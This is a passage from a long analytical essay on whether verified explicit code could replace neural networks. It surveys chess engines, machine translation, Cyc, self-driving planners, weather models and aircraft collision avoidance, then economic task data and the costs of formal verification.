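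The code would also have to consist of parts that someone can specify and prove things about, because otherwise a line-by-line copy of the weights would have a perfect ratio of 1. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or reported extracting readable code from a whole language model without losing performance.

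## What happened where code and networks competed in use

For decades, people wrote code by hand for tasks that neural networks now perform. Working systems in fields such as chess, translation and weather forecasting have used both methods, and developers often published their measurements when they switched.

### Chess

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have maintained since 2008, plays chess far better than any human. Its search tries sequences of moves, and its evaluation scores each position where the search stops. Until 2020, people wrote both parts. The evaluation added up points for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features. Volunteers tuned these points by playing versions of the program against each other in thousands of games.

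In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could do the evaluation instead. Each of its roughly 41,000 inputs stands for a fact such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". Most moves make one such fact false and another true, so the program can update the network's large first layer by subtracting the weights for the old fact and adding those for the new one, rather than recalculating the whole layer. Even so, the network roughly halves the number of positions the program can search per second, according to a page of Stockfish's documentation copied in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*.

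The network more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two versions, of which the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a win, its score *s* was 63%. Chess players convert such scores into a difference in Elo rating:

difference = 400 · log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ 93 points.

A second test, with more computing power and longer games, measured a gain of 89 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released a month later, used the network by default, and its developers had tuned the rest of the program to suit it. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over the previous version at about 130 points.

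Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to scoring 19% against it. Part of that gap probably arose because volunteers had moved their effort to the network. Networks have kept improving since. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

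Stockfish's search is still code, and it relies on alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it 0.3 points ahead. If the opponent has a reply to the next candidate move that cuts the lead to 0.1, the program can drop that candidate without examining the other replies. A short induction proves that this gives the same score as examining every line to the same depth. But Stockfish also skips many lines because they look unpromising, and the proof doesn't cover those.

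A neural network can play chess well without search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one that reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level but well below Stockfish. Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its developers were still refining the search by hand. They also fixed a rare bug in how the program detects repeated positions when *en passant* captures and pinned pieces are involved. Heavy testing had missed this bug, but a proof could have ruled it out because the rules of chess are easy to specify exactly.

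A network took over evaluation because evaluation was always an estimate. No program can work out perfect play in time. The developers trained their networks to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gives to positions. At first, those scores seem to have come from the hand-written evaluation, so the network learned to approximate the results of the code's slower search.

### Translation

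Early commercial translation programs, such as Systran, which dates from 1968, used dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. The German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen" translates word for word as "I have the book yesterday read". A program needs a rule that moves the verb, and more rules for sentences where moving it is wrong.

Such programs could work well on a narrow subject. From 1977 to 2001, the program METEO translated Canadian weather bulletins between English and French, handling about 80,000 words a day in its later years. Human translators had to change little of its output. The bulletins' small vocabulary and few sentence patterns made them the kind of closed domain Hatfield-Dodds would limit formal methods to.

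Around 1990, researchers at IBM replaced the rules with probabilities estimated from documents that existed in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament. For a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that maximised

P(*e*) · P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor measures how natural the English is, and the second how well it accounts for the French. Google moved most of its languages from Systran to a system of this kind by 2007. Anyone could read a single entry in its tables, but the system chose each translation by weighing millions of entries against one another. Rule-based programs stayed competitive longer for some language pairs. In 2009, human judges at an annual translation contest still ranked commercial rule-based programs among the best from English into German.

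Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016. In the paper that introduced the new system, Yonghui Wu and colleagues had people rate translations on a scale from 0 to 6. From English into Chinese, the statistical system averaged 4.04, the network 4.59 and human translators 4.99, so the network closed nearly 60% of the gap between the statistical system and human translators. From English into Spanish, it closed almost 90%. The test used isolated and fairly simple sentences, which probably made the network look better than it would have on harder text. Google's Jeff Dean later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000; the network's weights now did most of what the old code had done.

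Networks have since moved further ahead. In the 2024 contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, was among the winners for 9 of 11 language pairs. Rule-based translation is still used mainly between closely related languages with similar word order, such as Spanish and Catalan, which the free program Apertium translates using rules.

### Common sense

The translation rules lacked everyday knowledge as well as grammar. In 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a program could not translate "the box was in the pen" without knowing that a pen can be an enclosure for a child, and that a box is usually too big to fit inside a writing pen. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began writing down such knowledge by hand in a system called Cyc.

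Cyc states everyday facts and rules in formal logic and derives answers from them. Each answer comes with a chain of reasoning that a person can follow. Of all these systems, Cyc therefore came closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, though someone still has to make sure the facts and rules are entered correctly.

An early estimate was that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the actual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is under $7 and about eight minutes of work per assertion, so the cost came from the number of assertions rather than the difficulty of each one.

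The entries also conflicted with each other. For example, the rule that dead people stay dead is false in a vampire story. Lenat's team therefore divided the entries into thousands of contexts and required consistency only within each. General proof methods were too slow for so many entries, so the team added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs to speed up common cases.

In a 2003 trial, Cycorp (Lenat's company) and two other teams turned about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal rules, for roughly $10,000 a page. The best system did about as well as a student who narrowly passes the advanced high-school exam. Cycorp found customers in medicine and government, but it seems never to have published scores on the common-sense tests researchers use to compare language models, so the size of the gap between Cyc and those models is unknown. Lenat came to see the two approaches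 as complementary, and in 2023 he and Gary Marcus proposed that language models suggest answers and new entries for Cyc to check.

### Driving

Tesla's cars have long used neural networks to interpret camera images, but hand-written code once decided what the car should do. In early 2024, Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software that a single network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code that handled driving on city streets. Tesla seems to have published no controlled comparison of the two versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

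Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, explained the choice in 2025 by arguing that human values are very hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on how deep the puddle looks, how far one can see and what passengers will put up with. He also pointed out that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define, since a driver has to judge whether birds beside the road intend to cross or stay put.

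Tesla's driving network does not reliably follow rules that are simple to write down. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights. Hand-written code might have done no better in those cases, because a rule about stopping at red lights only works if the car detects the light.

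Public benchmarks separate planning from perception, and there the rules did much better. nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It tells the planner exactly where everything is and supplies a detailed map. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with a rule from 2000 for following another car:

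d*v*/d*t* = *a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²).

On an empty road, the car accelerates at up to *a* until its speed *v* reaches the target *v*₀, and the exponent δ sets how gradually it eases off. The car brakes when the distance *s* to the vehicle ahead becomes too small compared with the safety margin *s*\*. This rule alone scored 77 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 72 for the best learned planner tested.

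Their own planner, PDM-Closed, applies the rule with five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates the resulting 15 plans four seconds ahead, assuming everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92.

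A rule-based driving planner with an added neural network won the 2023 nuPlan contest against 24 other teams. The network corrected only the car's planned positions more than two seconds ahead, to improve the separate score for predicting what a human driver would do. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of the plan to steer the car, so the rules alone determined how it drove.

PDM-Closed won partly because the benchmark suited it. Its scoring closely resembled the benchmark's own, and the simulated traffic followed the same rule from 2000 that the planner used. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a description of nuPlan by its developers, warns that this may give rule-based planners an unfair advantage. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), Peng, Yao and colleagues replaced the traffic with cars driven by a network, and report that learned planners' strengths then show more clearly. But the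 traffic cannot explain the whole lead, because PDM-Closed also beat the best learned planner by 93 to 73 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

Learned planners have since caught up. The table shows scores for reactive traffic that Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected in *Mosaic*. The second set of scenarios, interPlan, concentrates on rare situations that require interaction with other drivers.

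| Planner | Standard scenarios | Rare scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule from 2000 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (network) | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive (network) | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| Gigaflow (network) | 93.8 | not reported |
| Mosaic (rules and network) | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive learned by imitating human drivers, while Gigaflow learned in simulation by driving among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that another network trained only this way now beats all the planners designed for nuPlan. The teacher network in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) scored 94.2 on the standard scenarios and 70.9 on the rare ones. But scores on the rare scenarios may not be comparable between papers, since *GRID-Planner* (2026) gives Diffusion Planner 52.9, more than twice the figure in the table.

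Mosaic runs PDM-Closed alongside a version of FlowDrive. A shared check rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a formula chooses between the plans that remain. If both plans fail the check, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of the 4.05 that each planner used on its own. At 15 metres per second, this shortens the stopping distance from 28 metres to 14. In 1,118 scenarios, Mosaic caused 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. Le Large and colleagues call the check verification, but it is a test of each plan during driving, not a proof, and it assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction.

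All of these planners were given the exact positions of the other cars. Look (2026) tested whether rules still work when a network has to find the cars, in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. He kept the perception part of UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan, and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook methods in turn. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner in a simulator with realistic images. The best method searches for a path that the car can physically follow around obstacles, then optimises speed and steering along it. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, without any tuning for that simulator.

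The explicit planner did best where the danger was easy to define. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. When another car deliberately steered at it, it did no better than UniAD, whose forecasts missed the turn. Better networks exist, and one scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The explicit planner also hit a car in 131 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner did, and Look does not establish how many of these crashes were due to perception.

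### Weather

Networks can win even where a compact algorithm exists. Weather forecasting had one long before anybody trained a network. The wind velocity **v**, for example, obeys

d**v**/d*t* = −(1/ρ)∇*p* − 2**Ω** × **v** + **g** + **F**,

where the terms on the right stand for air pressure, the Earth's rotation, gravity and friction. A few more equations cover heat, moisture and the conservation of mass.

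The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best programs based on these equations. In February 2025, it began regularly running a learned model, AIFS, alongside that program. ECMWF reported that AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20% on some, such as the tracks of tropical cyclones. AIFS also used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. A version that produces many possible forecasts at once followed in July 2025. In 2023, Google DeepMind had found that its network GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics program on 90% of 1,380 measures.

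The equations are accurate, but solving them in enough detail would take too much computing. ECMWF's physics program divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide, and the rising air in a thunderstorm may be only 1 km across. The program therefore uses hand-tuned approximate formulas, inside the term **F**, for clouds and everything else smaller than a cell. Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times the computing, because there are four times as many cells and each time step has to be half as long. Going from 9 km to 1 km would take more than 700 times as much. The program also needs about 1,900 steps for a ten-day forecast, whereas AIFS needs 40 steps of six hours each.

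AIFS still depends on ECMWF's physics program. It learned mainly from a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining observations with that program, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather made the same way. Physics programs also seem safer in unfamiliar conditions. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's program still beat leading networks, including GraphCast, at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

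ECMWF has put some simple physical limits back into its network, AIFS, as code. The final layer prevents impossible values such as negative rainfall, much like the line of code that limits the dose of an insulin pump. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, goes further. It solves the equations for large-scale air movement in ordinary code and uses a network only for processes too small for the grid.

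Even the physics program would be hard to verify usefully. One could try to prove that it solves its equations to within a certain error, but not that its forecast of rain will be correct.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions, the explicit program came first and engineers then trained networks to imitate it. The system chooses between five instructions, which are to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to carry on. Its designers described how two aircraft might move, assigned costs to collisions and unnecessary turns, and had a computer work out the expected cost *J* of every situation *x*:

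*J*(*x*) = min over *u* of [cost(*x*, *u*) + Σ P(*x*′ | *x*, *u*) · *J*(*x*′)],

where *u* is an instruction and *x*′ a situation that may follow. The result is a table that gives a score to each instruction in each situation.

The table took up more than 2 GB, too large for much of the certified hardware on aircraft. In 2016, Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. A later version uses 45 small networks with about 13,000 parameters each and takes up 2.4 MB. In simulated encounters, the 2016 networks did slightly better than the table. The researchers also shrank the table without a network, by storing nearly identical parts only once, and that version performed similarly.

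People can write useful specifications for this task because the inputs are a few distances, angles and speeds. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the 45 networks, including that they never advise carrying on in certain situations where an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which some networks violated other properties. An explicit table doesn't guarantee safety either. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved the conditions under which the instructions of a related system for piloted aircraft are safe, and found instructions in its table that conflicted with those conditions.

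Aviation has so far stayed with the table, which the 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu specifies. The networks are best known as a test case for verification tools. In 2021, researchers including Airbus engineers proposed using the networks where a proof shows that they agree well enough with the table, and keeping only the rest of the table on the aircraft.

### What remained code

People kept code where they could define a right answer without examples. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and whether a position has occurred three times. Geometry determines whether two cars would overlap, and rainfall by definition cannot be negative. Networks took over tasks that require estimates, such as judging how good a chess position is, predicting what a driver is about to do, or choosing a word that fits a sentence.

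Not all of those estimates are residual tasks. Stockfish's network, AIFS and the ACAS Xu networks all learned from the output of explicit programs, and they won by needing less time or memory. More computing can make up for some of that. Developers of chess programs commonly estimate that doubling the thinking time in fast games gains 50 to 70 Elo points. At that rate, Stockfish's old evaluation would need roughly 12 to 32 times as much computing to close its 250-point gap, and more in slow games, where each doubling gains less. Stockfish already played far better than any human with the old evaluation, so many users could accept the loss. More computing would not help in the same way with translation or common sense, because Systran and Cyc would only give the same answers sooner on a faster computer.

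### How far the record can be trusted

In every case, people wrote the code. Volunteers had tuned Stockfish's evaluation for twelve years, and writing Cyc's entries took thousands of person-years. A coding agent could write an entry in seconds, and Weng's Atari experiments suggest that agents can also maintain rules that people would have given up on. Agents would have greatly reduced the labor Cyc required, but they would not necessarily have fixed its slow reasoning or the conflicts between its entries.

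The developers also had little reason to value proof. Google and Tesla wanted a better product, and Stockfish and ECMWF, which don't seek a profit, judge changes by playing strength and forecast accuracy respectively. All four would have rejected a method that came with a proof but scored slightly lower. ACAS Xu, where regulators have to approve the software, is the only case in which the explicit version stayed in use even though a smaller network performed at least as well.

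Chess is an inexpensive way to test how much better AI-written code would do. A coding agent could write a new evaluation for Stockfish, keep the current search and play it against the network in tens of thousands of games, as the developers did in 2020. Poesia and Sampaio tested AI-written chess features, but they measured only how often the features, used without search, picked the same move as Stockfish. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment.

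## Economic data: which valuable tasks explicit code could cover

Chess, translation and driving make up only a small part of paid work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of all valuable work verified code could do. Economists have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) discusses what such scores measure and miss. These scores can't stand in for the missing estimate, because a language model may be able to do a task that nobody can specify. The best available substitutes are a study of the work computers took over when nearly all software was explicit code, and recent data on what people do with neural networks.

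### Rules that people can state

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes punched in cards. Modern examples include calculation, record-keeping and monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. They call a task nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as code. Examples include legal writing, managing people, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

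To explain why such rules are missing, they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Studying the theory of the motor car, for example, does not make someone a skilled driver. In a 2014 paper, Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had not taken over more work.

This is close to the competitiveness objection, but Polanyi's remark is about what people can put into words. An AI might be able to state rules that people follow without knowing them, so a task that was classified as nonroutine in 2003 may still have a compact algorithm.

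### What computers took over before neural networks

Examiners from the US Department of Labor rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales, such as finger dexterity. Autor and colleagues combined the ratings on five of these scales with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They expressed each rating as a percentile of the 1960 workforce, so the average on every scale was 50 in that year. The table shows how the averages changed after 1970.

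| Kind of task | Scale that stands for it | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | 46.2 | 41.3 |

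Both kinds of routine work grew during the 1960s. Their later decline was greatest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. In the 1990s, routine cognitive work fell within industries by an average of 3.6 points a decade, but the fitted trend implies a fall of only 0.1 points for an industry whose computer use did not grow. The same industries showed no significant pattern of this kind in the 1960s, before computers were common.

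Autor and colleagues note that neural networks played little part in these changes. Their study is therefore the best historical measure of how much work explicit code can do. It supports the view that code took over work whose rules could be stated, while people kept doing most other work.

This measure is still indirect because it tracks the content of jobs rather than what the software did. Nonroutine manual work also declined, fastest in the 1960s, so a task can shrink without computers taking it over. Finger dexterity is a loose proxy for following rules, and the Labor Department's examples include packing eggs and fruit, which was long difficult for robots. When Autor and colleagues used broader combinations of scales, the link between computers and declining routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s.

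The study also doesn't measure what share of work is routine. Its index of routine work averages 40% across industries, but the index gives all five scales the same average and then divides the scores on the two routine scales by the scores on all five, so it would average about 40% however much of the work was routine.

### From rules to specifications

Routine tasks often have something close to a specification, because the rules that clerks follow already determine the right answer. Tax law, for example, gives a formula for the tax due on a given income. Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language that follows the structure of legislation. While using it to write out the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. But US tax law lets a business deduct only "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and no formula determines which expenses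 qualify.

Converting data from one format to another has an even shorter specification. If *encode* converts a record and *decode* converts it back, one can require that

*decode*(*encode*(*x*)) = *x*

for every record *x*, which guarantees that the conversion loses nothing. It doesn't settle whether "03/04" in the original record means 3 April or March 4.

A hospital rota has simple requirements too. No nurse may work two shifts in a day, and every shift must have enough nurses. A short verified program can check any rota against these rules, including one proposed by a neural network. Finding a good rota may take a long search, and the nurses may disagree about whether it is fair.

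In each case, the specification covers the work left after someone has sorted the facts into fixed categories. It covers much less of drafting, design and advice. A specification can require that a contract include a termination clause or that a logo use only two colours, but a terrible contract or logo can meet these requirements.

### Professional work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI does work that professionals hand to a client or manager. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

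The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI, which created the test, later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4. Verified code would therefore have to compete with networks whose work experts usually rate at least as highly as a professional's. However, each task in the test comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, which real work often lacks.

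The grading also suggests that few of these tasks have a full specification. Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader, a language model, agreed with the experts about 66% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be over pairs of nearly equal quality. But if experts often disagree about which of two finished documents is better, they are unlikely to agree on a formal definition of a good one.

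### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete freelance projects, including product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. Most came from the online marketplace Upwork. On average, the freelancers had taken about 29 hours and charged about $630 per project. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

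The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. The projects were also much longer than GDPval's tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average, and more of them involved images, sound or 3D models.

A specification could help with only some of the failures. About 18% of the AI submissions had corrupt or unusable files, about 36% were incomplete, and about 46% were of poor quality, with some failing in several ways. A simple program could check that every file opens and that a video has the requested length, but nobody could write a similar check for whether an animation makes a product look attractive, which is usually what the client is paying for.

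### What people ask Claude to produce

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers what people use a network for, not how well it performs. An AI classifier labeled the main output of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, both in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In work conversations, the most common were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%).

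About a third of all conversations produced conversational answers, about a third produced written documents, about a sixth produced code or other technical work, and 7% had no identifiable output. If hardly any of the answers and documents have a useful specification, at most about a quarter of all conversations produced something that has one.

That fraction is a poor estimate of the share of valuable work. It leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's separate product for programmers, and counts a brief question the same as a day's programming. At work, a typical conversation about building an app uses more than 15 times as much text as a typical explanation. Over a third of weekday conversations are personal.

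The larger problem is that people use chatbots for work their other software can't do. Explicit code already runs payrolls, bank transfers and stock control, so these tasks hardly appear in Anthropic's data. A sample of what people ask of neural networks therefore understates how useful explicit code is.

Although ordinary software has calculated tax returns for decades, tax-related conversations were eight times as common around the US filing deadline in April as on an average day in May. Anthropic doesn't report what people asked, but many probably needed help deciding which rules applied to them rather than help with the calculation.

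Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. Anthropic describes the low-scoring tasks as easy to describe or specify, but a clear request such as "Translate this letter" can still lack a formal specification, because nobody can state formally what makes a translation good. Users may leave most of an app's design to Claude, but the result is code, so a proof can establish at least some of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would also allow a network to write that code.

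The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgment and an understanding of the situation. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have more of the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. But the survey measures opinions, and about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

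### A rough sorting

The table sorts tasks like those in these datasets by how much of each task a specification could cover. The sorting is a judgment and does not come from any published study.

| What a specification could cover | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nearly everything, once the facts are in fixed categories | Tax calculation, payroll, data conversion, retrieving records |
| Firm requirements, but not overall quality | Rotas, delivery schedules, apps, financial models, engineering drawings |
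| Only superficial features | Reports, legal drafting, translation, advice, graphic design, video |

Most of the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index seem to belong in the lower two rows. Explicit code already does much of the work in the top row, so verifying it would make existing software safer but would replace few neural networks. AI-written code and proofs could add most in the middle row.

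Researchers could measure this instead of guessing, using GDPval's 220 public tasks. For each task, an AI would write the best formal specification it could. A second AI would try to produce bad work that met the specification, and experts would judge the result. The share of tasks on which the second AI failed, weighted by wages, would be a first estimate of how much professional work can be formally specified.

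The variety of tasks is a further obstacle, because each kind needs its own specification. In the January 2026 index, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, of which the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. That share had fallen to 19% by February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Writing a specification is worth the effort for a task that a company repeats thousands of times a day, but rarely for one that somebody does once. Businesses that build Claude into their own software probably have more repetitive tasks. Anthropic (2025) found that these businesses handed over whole tasks in 77% of their use, compared with about half of use in the chat app.

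### Jobs made of linked steps

Most jobs combine steps from different rows of the table. Suppose verified code can do 90% of all steps, and that a job consists of ten steps, each with the same independent chance of being one that code can do. The chance that code can do the whole job is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so it covers only about 35% of jobs from start to finish. To cover half of all jobs, it would have to handle about 93% of the steps, and to cover 90% of jobs, about 99%.

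The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all the difficult steps were in a tenth of the jobs, code could complete the other 90%. If every job had exactly one difficult step, code could complete none.

The history of computers in offices suggests that difficult steps are widespread. In 1976, the Labor Department's handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern across 470 occupations, in which routine cognitive work declined most where computer use grew fastest. Computers took over some steps, while people kept the job and did more of the remaining steps.

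Covering part of a job is still valuable. If a job has ten equally long steps and code does nine of them almost instantly, a person who does only the tenth can complete nearly ten times as many jobs. The gain can't exceed tenfold, because the remaining step still takes a person's time. A network that did all ten steps well would remove this limit, so a ban on unverified networks would lose the most value in jobs where networks are good at the steps that code can't do.

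Networks also fail more often on jobs with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 69% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 2.5% of ten-step projects.

### Changing the task to suit the code

These estimates take each task as it is now, but people often change a task so that a simple machine can do it. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's observation from 1960 that "environmental control is a substitute for flexibility". They also point out that cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions even though they could not verify a signature. The machines ask for a PIN instead, which can be checked by comparing two short numbers.

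In the late 1950s, American banks began to print account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink, using characters designed for machines to read. People still wrote the amounts by hand, and by the early 2000s neural networks were reading them on more than a tenth of American cheques. Card payments and electronic transfers then removed the handwriting, so a neural network was no longer needed.

Barcodes did the same for recognising groceries. Nobody can specify what a tin of soup looks like in every photograph, but the 12 digits *d*₁ to *d*₁₂ of an American product code must satisfy an exact rule:

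3(*d*₁ + *d*₃ + … + *d*₁₁) + (*d*₂ + *d*₄ + … + *d*₁₂) is a multiple of 10.

If a scanner misreads one digit by an amount *e*, the total changes by *e* or 3*e*. Since *e* is between 1 and 9 in size, neither is a multiple of 10, so a program that checks this rule provably catches every single-digit error.

Redesigning a transport system can remove the need for computer vision. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and its engineers formally verified its safety-critical software. The trains run on a closed track, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off it, so the engineers did not have to specify how to recognize a pedestrian.

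In these examples, explicit code took over a task that people had done by recognising something, even though the code had not become any better at recognition. Estimates based on today's tasks may therefore understate what verified code could eventually cover. A law that restricted neural networks would also give companies a much stronger reason to redesign their work.

But redesign takes time and cooperation. Shops had little reason to buy scanners until manufacturers printed barcodes, which manufacturers had little reason to do until shops had scanners. Redesign also isn't always possible. A city can't put platform doors along every street, and nobody can label a tumour before it has been identified. Forms also lose information, because a patient who ticks "chest pain" may have left out the detail that would have worried a doctor. And they move some of the work to the customer, who has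 to figure out which box to tick.

Language models could make redesign cheaper by turning letters and conversations into completed forms, which verified code would process. A proof could cover all of that processing, but it would not show that the model had filled in the forms correctly.

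## What verification costs, and what remains when only part of a system is verified

Even when a task has a full specification, somebody has to write the proof. Verified code may also run more slowly than ordinary code, perform worse than a network, or be finished long after the network it replaces. So far, AI has reduced the work of writing proofs much more than it has reduced these other drawbacks.

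### Proofs written by hand

In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a microkernel, does only what its specification allows. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, put the total effort at about 25 person-years, of which 12 went into the kernel itself and most of the rest into tools and libraries. The kernel's share came to just under $350 per line of code. A demanding security certification that required less proof cost about $1,000 per line, so the price was reasonable for military systems. Klein conceded, however, that it ruled out "casual software development".

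The hand-written proof of seL4 has 165,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, or 19 to 1, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) on microkerneldude, the blog of seL4 developer Gernot Heiser. The ratio was lower for CompCert, a C compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source code requires. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and had five or six lines of proof for each line of compiler.

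Heiser warns that such ratios mean little, because they ignore how much each team proved. Proving that a sorting program's output is in order takes less work than also proving that it contains the right numbers, although the code is the same. He points to a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If a specification of size *S* costs *cS*² to prove, dividing it into *k* independent parts reduces the total to

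*k* · *c*(*S*/*k*)² = *cS*²/*k*,

so ten parts cost a tenth as much as the whole. Heiser doubts that anyone could have divided seL4 this way, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. Code extracted from a network would have the same problem if its rules interacted.

### Proofs written by AI

The vericoding results that Tegmark cites count a task as solved if any of nine language models solved it. The table gives these combined figures and those for the best single model, from Bursuc and colleagues. The last row covers only seven models. Verus is a verification tool for the programming language Rust.

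| Task | Any of the models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Write code and proof in Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Write code and proof in Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Write code and proof in Lean | 27% | 17.9% |
| Prove existing code in Dafny | 96% | 89% |

The often-quoted rise from 68% to 96% in proving existing code compares one model in 2024 with the combined successes of seven in 2025. The best single model's score rose from 68% to 89%, which is still a large gain. But in this test, a model only has to add the hints that Dafny needs to check a finished program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classifies this as local repair, a narrower task than writing a verified program.

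The vericoding problems are also small. Their solutions typically take fewer than 100 lines, and success rates fell as solutions got longer. On arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, the nine models together solved 48% of the tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated specifications.

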